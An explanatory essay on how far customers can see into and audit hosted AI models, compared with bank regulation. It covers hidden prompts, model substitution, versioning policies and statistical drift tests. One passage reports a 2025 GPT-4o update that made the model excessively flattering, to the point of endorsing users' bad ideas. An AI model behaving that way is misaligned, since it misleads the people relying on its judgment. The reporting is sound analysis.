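# Transparency and auditability of hosted AI models, compared with the regulation of banks

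## What a hosted language model is, and who can see into it or into a bank

A hosted language model runs on the servers of a company, called the provider, which may or may not have trained the model. A customer, an organisation that builds a product or process on the model, sends text over a network to an endpoint (a network address plus a model name) and gets text back. The customer never holds the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that distinguish one model from another. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models this way, and Anthropic to its Claude models.

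Customers of a hosted model therefore depend on a system they cannot inspect. Bank customers are in a similar position, but governments have long required banks to disclose information, keep records, allow inspections and give notice of changes.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose an insurer's software asks a hosted model to summarise a policyholder's complaint. The request contains the model's name, the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the complaint and some settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists dozens of settings, including a cap on the answer's length and a level of reasoning effort.

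Some customers buy through a gateway, a reseller that offers many companies' models at one address. A gateway can swap in a cheaper model for all requests or only some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tries to measure this risk and cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with nine billion weights. An insurer that buys directly from the developer avoids the risk of a gateway swapping the model.

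The provider's routing software picks the machines that handle each request, and it can misroute requests by accident. InfoQ (2025), summarising Anthropic's account of three faults in August and September 2025, reports that misrouting affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

The text that goes into the model may include words the insurer did not write. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that he asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface (API), without supplying it, and got the right one. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone writing for the company confirmed an earlier case. OpenAI had added a sentence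 to GPT-4o mini's system prompt stating where the model's knowledge ended, because the model made more mistakes about recent events without it. Developers in another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, complained that they could no longer make their test prompts match what their live products send, and asked for a way to opt out.

A short instruction can measurably affect a model's performance. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, on April 16, 2026. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Customers who called the models through the API were unaffected because the line was in Claude Code's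 system prompt.

The model name in the request is supposed to select the weights. Some names fix a version, but others, called aliases, can move to a newer one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists ways the model that answers can differ from the one advertised. It may be a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, or a variant with further training.

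A provider may also run the right model at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so rounding the weights (quantisation) saves memory and money, but it also shifts the output slightly. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that sold the same model under the same name and detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to precision and to the low-level code that does the arithmetic.

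The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it yields a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In a sample reply to a greeting on OpenAI's reference page, the first token is "Hello" with a probability of about 73%, and "Hi" has about 27%. The same model with the same input would open with "Hi" roughly one time in four. If those figures hold at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature would raise "Hello" to about 88%. Different answers to the same question therefore don't prove that the provider changed anything. Sampling can also malfunction. The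 other two faults that InfoQ describes, a misconfigured server and a compiler bug, corrupted the selection of tokens.

Many models generate reasoning before the answer. Others call tools, such as web search, and receive the results as new input. The customer's software runs some tools, and the provider runs others on its own servers.

Automated filters also check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to an Anthropic help article. They cover all the material that enters the model, including files and search results, so text that nobody at the insurer typed can set one off. When that happens on the API, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer gets an ordinary response with a refusal marker and, in most cases, the policy area concerned. A customer can opt to have a second model answer instead, and the response then names that model. After a switch, later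 requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour.

OpenAI handles flagged requests differently from one product to another. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company reroutes requests that look like hacking to an older model, GPT-5.2, and notifies the user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that API customers get an error code instead, and that after repeated flags a whole organisation can temporarily lose access if it does not label its end users individually.

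### What the customer sees

The table shows what a response reveals about each layer, based on the response formats in OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Create a Message*.

| Layer | What it settles | What the response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Which machines, and sometimes which model, handle the request | A model name |
| Hidden instructions | Text the provider adds to the input | No copy of the text |
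| Weights | What the model has learned | A model name |
| Precision | How finely the provider stores the weights | Nothing |
| Sampling | Which token comes next | The text, and from some providers the probabilities |
| Reasoning | Intermediate text before the answer | A token count, and at Anthropic a summary on request |
| Filters | Whether a request or an answer goes through | A marker or error code, often with a category |
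| Tools | What outside information enters | Calls to the customer's own tools in full; for Anthropic's web tools, also a count of uses |

Providers differ in how much they show. In March 2025 Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven of them and found that four, including Anthropic, returned no token probabilities. Providers can also reduce what they show. OpenAI's API has a response field called the system fingerprint, a code for the configuration behind the endpoint, which lets customers notice when that configuration changes. By October 2026 OpenAI had marked the field as deprecated, meaning that it advises against relying on it. It had also deprecated the seed, a companion setting that customers use to request repeatable sampling.

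Everything in the right-hand column except the text itself is a statement by the provider. The provider's server fills in the model name, and it can fill in the same name whether or not that model produced the text.

### Transparency, auditability and explainability

People often use these three words interchangeably, though a system can have one of the properties without the others.

Transparency means that someone outside a system receives information about it. In its report on its 2025 faults, for example, Anthropic named the causes and stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, praised the detail and quoted the company's remark that it does not usually share so much about its infrastructure. But customers can only read such a report. Anthropic holds the logs, the routing rules and the compiler, so nobody outside can check the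 report against the evidence. There is no sign that it was untrue, but even a sincere provider can be wrong about its own service, at least for a while. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

Auditability is an outsider's ability to check claims about a system against evidence that the claimant does not control. It does not require understanding how the system works. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026), an essay on supervising banks that use AI, describes paired testing of a lending model. A tester submits two loan applications that are identical except for details that suggest the applicant's race or gender, then compares the decisions. The tester writes the applications and keeps the results, so the bank cannot alter the evidence. A pattern of unequal decisions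 would count against a claim of equal treatment even if nobody could explain how the model's weights produce it.

Explainability is a person's ability to follow why a system gave a particular output. Older credit scorecards were explainable because, as Juneja and Sane point out, they were short lists of weighted factors, each with a stated reason. A language model also gives reasons when asked, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, and they can be false. Cai and colleagues gave three models, made by Google, Mistral and Alibaba, a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, a model made by Meta. The models then named themselves correctly far less often, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt. When the researchers asked models about their size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. These questions were about what a model is, and its reasons for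 giving an answer are harder to check. But if a model can be wrong about who made it, the reasons it gives for its answers should not be trusted automatically either.

### Who can see into a bank

A depositor lends money to a bank and can see almost nothing of what the bank does with it. Insurance protects most depositors. If a bank fails, the public scheme pays up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account ownership in the United States, and generally up to €100,000 per depositor and bank in the European Union. A shareholder owns part of the bank, is last to be paid if it fails, and relies on its published accounts.

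An external auditor is an independent accounting firm that tests those accounts. Because the bank pays the firm, people have long worried about its independence. But the firm can inspect contracts and ledgers and ask outside parties to confirm what they owe or hold. Its opinion covers whether the accounts are fairly stated, not whether the bank is well run.

The supervisor makes that judgement. It is a public authority that oversees banks continuously and sends in its own inspectors, called examiners. Examiners can demand internal records that depositors and shareholders don't see, and most of what they find stays confidential.

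The United States divides bank supervision among three federal agencies and state banking departments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks.

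In the EU, the European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones. The European Banking Authority drafts detailed standards for the whole Union but does not supervise individual banks. The Single Resolution Board plans for the failure of large euro-area banks. Deposit insurance remains national.

A bank's customer cannot inspect the bank either. Insurance makes inspection less necessary, and the auditor and the supervisor inspect the bank instead. Does the customer of a hosted model have any similar protection, and if not, which of the banking arrangements could be applied to hosted models?

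The two cases overlap when a bank uses a hosted model. Juneja and Sane observe that supervisors could once inspect a bank's scorecard, but banks now rent models that they cannot fully inspect themselves. They doubt that demanding more documentation will help, and propose that banks record every decision and the version of the system that made it. For a hosted model, the bank would have to copy the version identifier from the provider's response.

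### Statute, rule and guidance

How much each of these arrangements can secure depends on its legal force. A legislature passes a statute, such as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Act. An agency makes binding rules under powers that a statute gives it, and in the United States it usually publishes a draft and takes comments first. Breaking a statute or a binding rule can bring penalties.

Supervisory guidance describes what an agency regards as good practice, but it is not binding. One example is the guidance on model risk management that the three US agencies issued in April 2026. In 2021 the same agencies adopted rules confirming that guidance lacks the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action based on guidance alone. Banks still tend to follow it, because an examiner who sees them depart from it may conclude that the underlying practice is unsafe, and unsafe practice breaches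 the statute.

EU legal terms can mislead American readers. An EU regulation is legislation that applies directly in every member state, so it is closer to a US statute than to an agency's regulation. A directive requires member states to reach a result through their own laws. Binding technical standards rank below both, and are drafted by the European Banking Authority and adopted by the European Commission. The Authority also issues guidelines, which are less binding. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply with them, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must give its reasons.

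A provider's documentation belongs to none of these categories. Unless a contract or law requires otherwise, OpenAI can withdraw a response field and Anthropic can reword a hidden instruction at any time.

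## What a model version name promises

Suppose the insurer tests a hosted model in January, approves it for summarising complaints, and finds in June that the summaries have become worse. Its requests still use the same model name. Whether the insurer is still using the model it approved depends on which of at least four meanings of "the same model" is intended.

### Four tests of sameness

Under the narrowest definition, the weights test, two answers come from the same model if the same weights produced them. A provider that promises not to retrain a snapshot is promising roughly this. The stack test also requires everything else between the request and the answer to match, including hidden instructions, numerical precision, sampling software, filters and routing.

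The output test ignores the machinery and looks at the answers. Let $P_1(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an endpoint returns answer $y$ to request $x$ in January, and $P_2(y \mid x)$ the same probability in June. The endpoint passes if

$$P_1(y \mid x) = P_2(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

Answers to the same request can vary even without random sampling. A developer's guide by alivedise cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The temperature was zero, so the software should have chosen the highest-scoring token every time. But servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Applying the output test therefore requires many samples and some statistical analysis.

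The task test checks only whether the endpoint still does the customer's job about as well as before. The endpoint passes when $A_1 - A_2 \le \delta$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the shares of acceptable answers in January and June, and $\delta$ is the largest fall the customer will tolerate. The insurer might grade 500 summaries each time and accept a fall of up to two percentage points.

The table applies the tests to five changes that a provider could make without changing the model name, or that could arise from one request to the next.

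| Case | Weights test | Stack test | Output test | Task test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision falls from 16 bits to 8 | Unclear | Fails | Fails, usually by a little | Probably passes |
| The provider edits a hidden instruction | Passes | Fails | Fails | Depends on the edit |
| The provider adds a filter | Passes | Fails | Fails for requests that the filter stops | Depends on the customer's subject |
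| An alias moves to a newer snapshot | Fails | Fails | Fails | Performance may rise or fall |
| An unchanging router picks among unchanging models | Fails from one request to the next | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Reduced precision complicates the weights test. A provider that converts a model's weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers without retraining could sincerely say that the model is the same, even though the numbers on the server are different.

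Hidden instructions make the stack test hard to apply. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT without changing the name, and that change seems worth counting. But Willison found that GPT-5 receives the current date in hidden text, so a strict reading of the test would make it a new model every day. Anyone who uses the test has to list which differences matter.

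A filter affects some users more than others. One for biological hazards could block much of a toxicology laboratory's work while a travel agency noticed no change.

A router produces a mixture. If it sends request $x$ to model $k$ with probability $r_k(x)$, the customer gets answers from

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k r_k(x)\, P_k(y \mid x).$$

The mixture stays fixed as long as the routing probabilities and the models do, even though consecutive answers come from different weights. If the provider sends a larger share of requests to a cheaper model, the mixture changes even though the models themselves have not. The mixture also changes if the routing depends on how busy the servers are.

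Customers mostly care whether the model performs their task within tolerance, but the provider can't promise this because it doesn't know the task or the tolerance. Written policies therefore concentrate on the weights, which the provider controls along with the rest of the stack, and customers have to work out what that means for their own task.

### What the providers promise in writing

The table summarises the policies of three large providers as of late 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecations page and Google's model list. The policies are voluntary unless a customer's contract makes them binding.

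| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names meant to stay fixed | Weights and configuration do not change | OpenAI recommends pinned versions for consistency | "Stable" models "usually don't change" |
| Names meant to move | Aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | Aliases such as chat-latest | Names ending in "latest" |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 60 days for publicly released models | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | 2 weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models |
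| What happens to requests afterwards | They fail | They fail | They fail, or go to a newer model |

Anthropic makes the most specific promise, that each model ID maps to one fixed snapshot and an updated version gets a new ID. But the format of a name doesn't always show whether it is fixed. Before the 4.6 generation, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. In late 2025 Anthropic typically moved such aliases within a week of a new release. In contrast, claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, although it also has no date. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that this name is a moving pointer, and the guide by alivedise makes this mistake by listing it among silently updated aliases. A customer can check a name by sending it to the API endpoint described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, which returns the underlying ID.

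The promise does not cover the serving infrastructure. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same, and that these updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". It tells customers who notice a change on a previously stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. It does not promise to announce these updates, and it does not say whether numerical precision is part of the fixed configuration or the changeable infrastructure. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, from October 2025, stated more broadly that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change".

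The settings a customer can use may also change. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, which returns an error if a request includes them.

Anthropic now gives less notice before it retires a model. Its deprecation history shows 181 days' notice for Claude 2 in 2025 and 189 days for Claude 3 Opus, but every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, close to the minimum. However, Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, will stay available until at least November 9, 2027. Anthropic emails retirement notices to customers with active deployments on its own API. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own schedules.

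OpenAI offers longer minimum notice, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. It emails customers who are actively using the model and puts the shutdown date in a field that their software can read. Some customers may be able to keep a model running after that date by buying dedicated capacity. OpenAI has not always given the minimum notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. That was three months' notice, but the policy's minimum for generally available models is six months, and OpenAI cites no safety or compliance reason in the schedule.

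People who use ChatGPT directly get less warning than API customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, while the model remained available through the API. The company had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after subscribers said they needed more time.

OpenAI's policy is looser about changes between versions. A copy of its API reference hosted by Apidog classes changes in how a model responds to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible, a term that normally means existing software will keep working. But a new snapshot can respond differently to the insurer's unchanged system prompt without OpenAI counting that as a breaking change. OpenAI advises customers to pin a version and write their own evaluations.

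Some of OpenAI's aliases are meant to change. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved chat-latest to a newer model on November 24, 2026. It said it would keep updating the alias regularly and recommended the GPT-6.2 family for production instead. Customers can find it hard to find out when an alias moved. In a forum thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer asked when gpt-4o had begun to point at its August 2024 snapshot. Another user replied with an unofficial list of aliases and their current targets, but it didn't include the date of the change.

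Google gives clearer dates for such changes. It promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias, and it records changes in a public log. In January 2026, for example, it pointed gemini-pro-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. But Google has also switched the model behind some names it calls stable. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated gemini-3.5-flash, which its model list uses as an example of a stable model, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It did the same with gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, on August 13. Google's log contains no earlier warning of either change, although customers may have received one by email.

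Google gave more warning in later cases. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google said on November 2 that from December 1 it would send requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge the newer model's prices. It also said that some existing code would break because the two models accept different settings. On December 1 it gave two weeks' notice that it would send requests for gemini-4-argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. It warned that Carbon can spend more tokens on reasoning, which would raise costs and slow responses.

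Google announced these changes, but a customer who misses the notice may go on receiving answers under the old name from a model it has never tested. If the customer misses a notice from Anthropic or OpenAI, it gets an error on the retirement date and has to fix it. Many customers will prefer rerouting because it keeps their product running, but an error would probably be safer for the insurer, or for a bank that has to document which model made a decision.

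### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of changing behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Each snapshot had its own name, so the results show how behaviour could change for a customer who called the alias gpt-4 when OpenAI moved it, or who had to leave the March snapshot when OpenAI retired it. They don't show that a snapshot changed after release. OpenAI had warned, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, that a new version might do worse at some tasks, and said this was why it let customers pin a version.

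In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran the test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that all the models were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

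Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composites to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. With equal numbers of each kind, overall accuracy is the average of the two:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{prime}} + A_{\text{composite}}\right)$$

A model that calls every number composite scores 50% on the revised test, and the June version called nearly every number composite. If the March version's 97.6% accuracy on primes carried over to that test, its accuracy on composites must have been about $2 \times 84.0 - 97.6 = 70.4\%$, whereas a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 0% on them.

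The two results seem to conflict because the tests used composites of different difficulty. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and about 95% have a prime factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes together and excluded any product with a factor below 30, so their numbers came from the hardest 5% or so. Most likely, GPT-4 in March could recognise easy composites and guessed on hard ones. The claim that the models were equally bad therefore holds only for the hard numbers.

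The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. When Chen and colleagues instructed the models to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version about 4, enough for only a yes or no. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version's. Narayanan and Kapoor also found the steps missing in June, but doubted that they had been worth much. In one March answer, the model listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor, then, without doing any of the divisions, wrote that none of them worked.

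Chen and colleagues also asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and again it had stopped writing out steps. GPT-3.5 improved on both this task and the prime-number task, so the decline was not general.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper showed a change in behaviour but not in capability. By capability they mean what a model can do with at least one prompt, and by behaviour what it does with a particular prompt. Pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, gives a model its capabilities. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which they repeat often. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor added that slightly different prompts could still bring out the old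 ability.

The distinction between capability and behaviour is sound, but it helps a customer less than it might seem to. In the code-writing test, the June version added text around its programs, and Chen and colleagues counted those answers as failures because they would not run unedited. A person would delete the extra text in seconds, but a product that passed the answer straight to a computer would break. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a customer's prompts fit a particular behaviour, and that when it shifts, knowing that the capability survives is "little comfort".

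Willison (2023) took a similar view. He doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but he thought the lack of release notes might be the most important issue. He argued that developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

### Changes under an unchanged name

The model's version name stayed the same during the incidents of 2025 and 2026, and in most of them users noticed a problem before the provider had found the cause.

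On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering, to the point of endorsing users' bad ideas. Users complained publicly within a couple of days. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and published explanations on April 29 and May 2. Automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models in future. Customers who called a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API kept the version they had.

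The following month, Google changed the model behind a name that included a date. On May 6, 2025 it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the previous preview's name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the new model. Developers protested on Google's forum that the company had swapped the model silently. Google had recorded the change in its log, but only on the day of the release, so nobody had time to test. On June 26 it redirected the name again, to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer who adopted the March name in early April and never edited its code would have used three different models in under three months.

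Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025 were accidents. The company dates the earliest, the misrouting of some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, to August 5. It affected under 1% of those requests until a routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 made it much worse. Users had been reporting poor answers since early August, but Anthropic at first had trouble telling these reports from ordinary variation. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. Anthropic published its full explanation on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

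None of the three faults changed the weights. An insurer that had pinned a snapshot would have received some corrupted answers even though the weights were exactly the ones it was promised. Anthropic now warns of changes in routing and sampling, but "minor differences" would understate the worst of what happened in 2025.

The closest parallel in 2026 is Claude Code. Users who had complained in March waited at least 20 days for Anthropic's explanation, which it published no earlier than April 20. The limit on answer length that Anthropic added on April 16 came too late to explain those complaints. But companies whose programmers used Claude Code were exposed to such edits in a way that API customers were not, because Anthropic could change the tool's instructions without changing the model's name.

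## What a customer can verify from outside

A customer cannot see the provider's servers, but it can keep the answers it receives. The insurer can save its January summaries, collect new ones in June and compare the two sets. The provider cannot alter that evidence afterwards. But answers vary even when the provider has changed nothing, so a difference between the two sets may not be evidence of a change.

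### Why identical requests get different answers

Random sampling causes most of the variation, but answers differ even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. If a machine kept only three, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come to 1,250. The order of additions therefore affects the total, as in this example in ordinary computer arithmetic:

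$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

A hosted model can answer the same request differently because the server processes requests together in batches of varying size. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic (kernels) divide up the additions differently for large and small batches, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame the processor's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects this explanation because it ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. The server would return the same answers if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but each customer sees only its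 own requests, so the variation looks random to the customer.

Rounding differences of this kind can change the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used serving program, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

Providers could remove this variation, but their models would run more slowly. SGLang and a rival program, vLLM, both have deterministic modes, but Xin and colleagues found that these modes took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system reduced the slowdown to between 4% and 17%. According to *Vosti* (2026), the two deterministic modes still produce mismatches, because batch size isn't the only thing that varies. A server may also split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work from an earlier request.

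Customers currently need statistics to detect changes. If determinism required little extra computing, the insurer could instead resend a January request in June, and a single different token would show that something had changed. It wouldn't identify the cause, since new hardware or a new version of the serving program can also alter the rounding.

### Testing for a change

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) applies this test to hosted models. The customer uses the same prompts and settings to draw one sample of answers from a reference distribution $P$ and another from the endpoint's distribution $Q$. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The customer assumes that $P = Q$ and rejects that assumption only if the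 samples differ by more than chance would easily explain.

Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its significance level is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power is the probability of an alarm when there has been a change of a given size. With a fixed number of prompts, lowering the significance level also lowers the power.

Suppose the insurer grades each summary as acceptable or not, and the true share of acceptable summaries falls from $p_1 = 0.84$ to $p_2 = 0.80$. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of prompts it needs for each version is about

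$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.2944}{0.0016} \approx 1{,}450.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level. The 0.84 in the first bracket comes from the power and equals $p_1$ only by coincidence. The insurer would have to grade about 2,900 summaries in total. If it graded 500 per version, it would detect the fall only about 38% of the time. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, so a fall of two points, the most the insurer was willing to accept, would take about 5,500 per version. A fall of ten points would take only about 260.

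The insurer needs fewer complaints if it uses the same ones both times and compares the grades one by one. Suppose the summaries of 7% of the complaints go from acceptable to unacceptable and 3% go the other way. The net fall is again four points, but about 490 complaints are enough, because the 90% whose grades stay the same add no noise to the comparison. The saving shrinks if many grades change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this kind of noise in their study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version again, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

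If the insurer tests daily at the 5% level, it will get about $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms a year even if the provider changes nothing. Dividing the 5% by 365 would reduce this to about one false alarm every twenty years, but each daily test would then need about 4,000 graded summaries to keep the same statistical power.

It is usually better to let evidence build up from one day to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring of this kind with an alarm time

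$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\},$$

which is the first day $t$ on which the accumulated evidence $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$. Raising $b$ makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. Small daily samples can then reveal a lasting change that none of them would show alone.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta does for Llama. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of such a model and use it as the reference.

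The test that Gao and colleagues recommend needs no grading, because it compares the texts directly. It uses a kernel, which in statistics means a function that measures how similar two items are (the word has nothing to do with the programs above). Their kernel $k(y, y')$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test then compares similarity within each sample to similarity between the samples:

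$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\left[k(y_P, y'_P)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(y_Q, y'_Q)\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(y_P, y_Q)\right]$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Here $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are two answers from the reference, and $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are two from the endpoint. If the distributions are the same, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. To estimate this noise, the tester can pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times, and recalculate the result for each split. If the real split gives a larger result than 95% of the random ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

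In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations per passage. The altered versions had lower precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test's median power was 77.4%. It was weaker when it compared characters instead of tokens, as an API often requires. When comparing characters, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time.

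They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the 16-bit version, so serving the model at 16 bits did not by itself cause a failure. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Only two of the nine companies had told customers about an optimisation that would alter the answers.

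A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't show whether they are worse. On a set of programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The insurer would therefore still have to grade some summaries after a failed test.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make heavier use of the local copy, which costs little to query. For each prompt they take one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the copy. They score every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to the copy, and find the position of the endpoint's answer among the 100:

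$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of the copy's answers that score lower than the endpoint's}}{100}$$

The test breaks ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so over many prompts the values of $r_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values bunch together, the models differ.

The researchers measured statistical power while varying the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the results. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute had a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules. For 4-bit versions of three models, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate. The older kernel test did about as badly on these 8-bit versions, so a customer is unlikely to notice this common way of saving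 money from short samples of text.

A trivial difference in output can also distort a test's results. In a trial on live services, the kernel test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the kernel test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. Their own test had flagged it in 19% of trials before the space was restored. For most customers the kernel test's first result would be a false alarm, though a missing space can break software that expects one.

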